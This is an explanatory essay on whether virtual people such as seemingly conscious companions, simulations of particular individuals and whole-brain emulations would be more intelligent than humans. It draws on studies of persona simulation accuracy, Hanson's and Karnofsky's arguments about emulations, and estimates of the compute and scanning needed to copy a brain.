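Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind, is worried about AI that seems conscious. *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025) describes "Seemingly Conscious AI", a system that would show every outward sign of consciousness but, he assumes, have no inner experience. Its features would include fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims about its own experience, apparent desires, and the freedom to set goals and use tools. He says developers could build such a system within two or three years, using ordinary prompts and code with models they can already rent. He fears that people will then campaign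 for the rights of AI systems, and he wants the industry to agree not to build AI that seems conscious.

His essay is an argument that he himself calls highly speculative. His confidence that such a system would not be conscious can be challenged, since he also says that scientists have 22 or so competing theories of consciousness. But hardly anything in his recipe requires the model to become smarter. Memory, personality and a habit of talking about its feelings would make a companion much more like a person without making it better at physics.

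A companion could also become much more intelligent without its user noticing. If its model became ten times better at research, someone who talks to it about work and sleep would have few ways to find out, just as people can't easily tell a very clever friend from a brilliant one over dinner. The gain would show in the quality of its advice, perhaps years later, if someone kept track of how that advice turned out.

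### Simulating a particular person

A virtual person meant to simulate a particular individual, such as a late grandmother or a customer in a market survey, is instead judged by how closely its answers match that individual's. If the grandmother would have got a sum wrong, the simulation should too, and solving problems she couldn't would make it a worse copy. A perfect simulation would therefore be exactly as intelligent as the individual.

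Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford tested how closely language models can imitate particular people. In 2024 they had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the model matched the person's answers about 69% of the time. When the people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as the people themselves. On economic games, where players decide how much money to share or risk, the corresponding figure was 66%.

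Later work by researchers at Columbia University was less encouraging. They built "digital twins" of people who had answered hundreds of survey questions, then compared the twins with the originals on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and its original's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The twins' answers also varied less than people's do. The Stanford study may have scored better partly because of its questions, since much of what a person will say about religion or politics can be predicted from a two-hour conversation about their life.

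A company could let a virtual Marie Curie draw on all of the model's knowledge, but this wouldn't make the model any cleverer. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues added 162 different roles to models' instructions, including experts in the subject of the question, and tested the models on 2,410 factual questions. The models did no better with a role than without one. The virtual Curie would have the same ability as the model, and would stop resembling Curie wherever it used knowledge that she didn't have.

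### Copying a brain

A whole-brain emulation would also start at one person's level of intelligence, since it would be a working copy of that person's brain. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, in essays from 2021, argue that emulations would still transform the world, because software can be copied and sped up.

Hanson expects employers to copy the most productive people, so that most of a vast population of emulations would descend from fewer than a thousand humans. A typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Karnofsky first imagines a machine that instantly copies anyone. Economies grow largely because people have ideas that produce wealth, but wealth doesn't quickly produce more people. With the copying machine it would, and each round of growth could drive the next. Digital people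 would have an even larger effect, since a worker could make a hundred copies of herself for an urgent job.

A copy of a person's brain running at a thousand times human speed would finish a forty-year career in about two weeks, but it would achieve only what that person could have achieved in forty years. On a test with no time limit, it would score the same as the original. In Bostrom's terms, such copies would add speed and number but not quality. Hanson doesn't expect editing to add much quality either, because he thinks people will learn to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to make more than small changes.

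Selection would help somewhat, because the average emulation would be as able as the best people now alive. The best people working together for thousands of subjective years might also invent something more able than themselves. But someone who wanted a companion would gain little from speed. To a mind running a thousand times faster, a sentence that takes ten seconds to say would last nearly three hours. The emulation would spend most of its life waiting unless its owner slowed it to a human pace. It would then be a friend with human-level intelligence and its own views about being owned.

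Running a virtual person faster also takes more hardware. In a 2008 report, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if it's enough to model each neuron's signals, and about 10²² if the electrical behaviour within each neuron matters. On the first estimate, a data centre that does 10²¹ operations a second could run a thousand people at normal speed, or one person at a thousand times normal speed. On the second, it couldn't run even one person in real time.

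Researchers are nowhere near being able to simulate a human brain. They mapped the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and simulations still don't reproduce everything the worm does. In October 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simplified simulation based on that map correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar. But it describes how flies in general react, and a copy of a person would have to include what that person had learned. Wiring diagrams don't directly record how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

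A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. The largest detailed scan of human brain tissue, published in 2024, covers about a cubic millimetre and takes up 1,400 terabytes. The whole brain is more than a million times larger, so scanning it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes. The scientists had to cut the tissue into about 5,000 slices to photograph it, so scanning a whole brain this way would destroy it.
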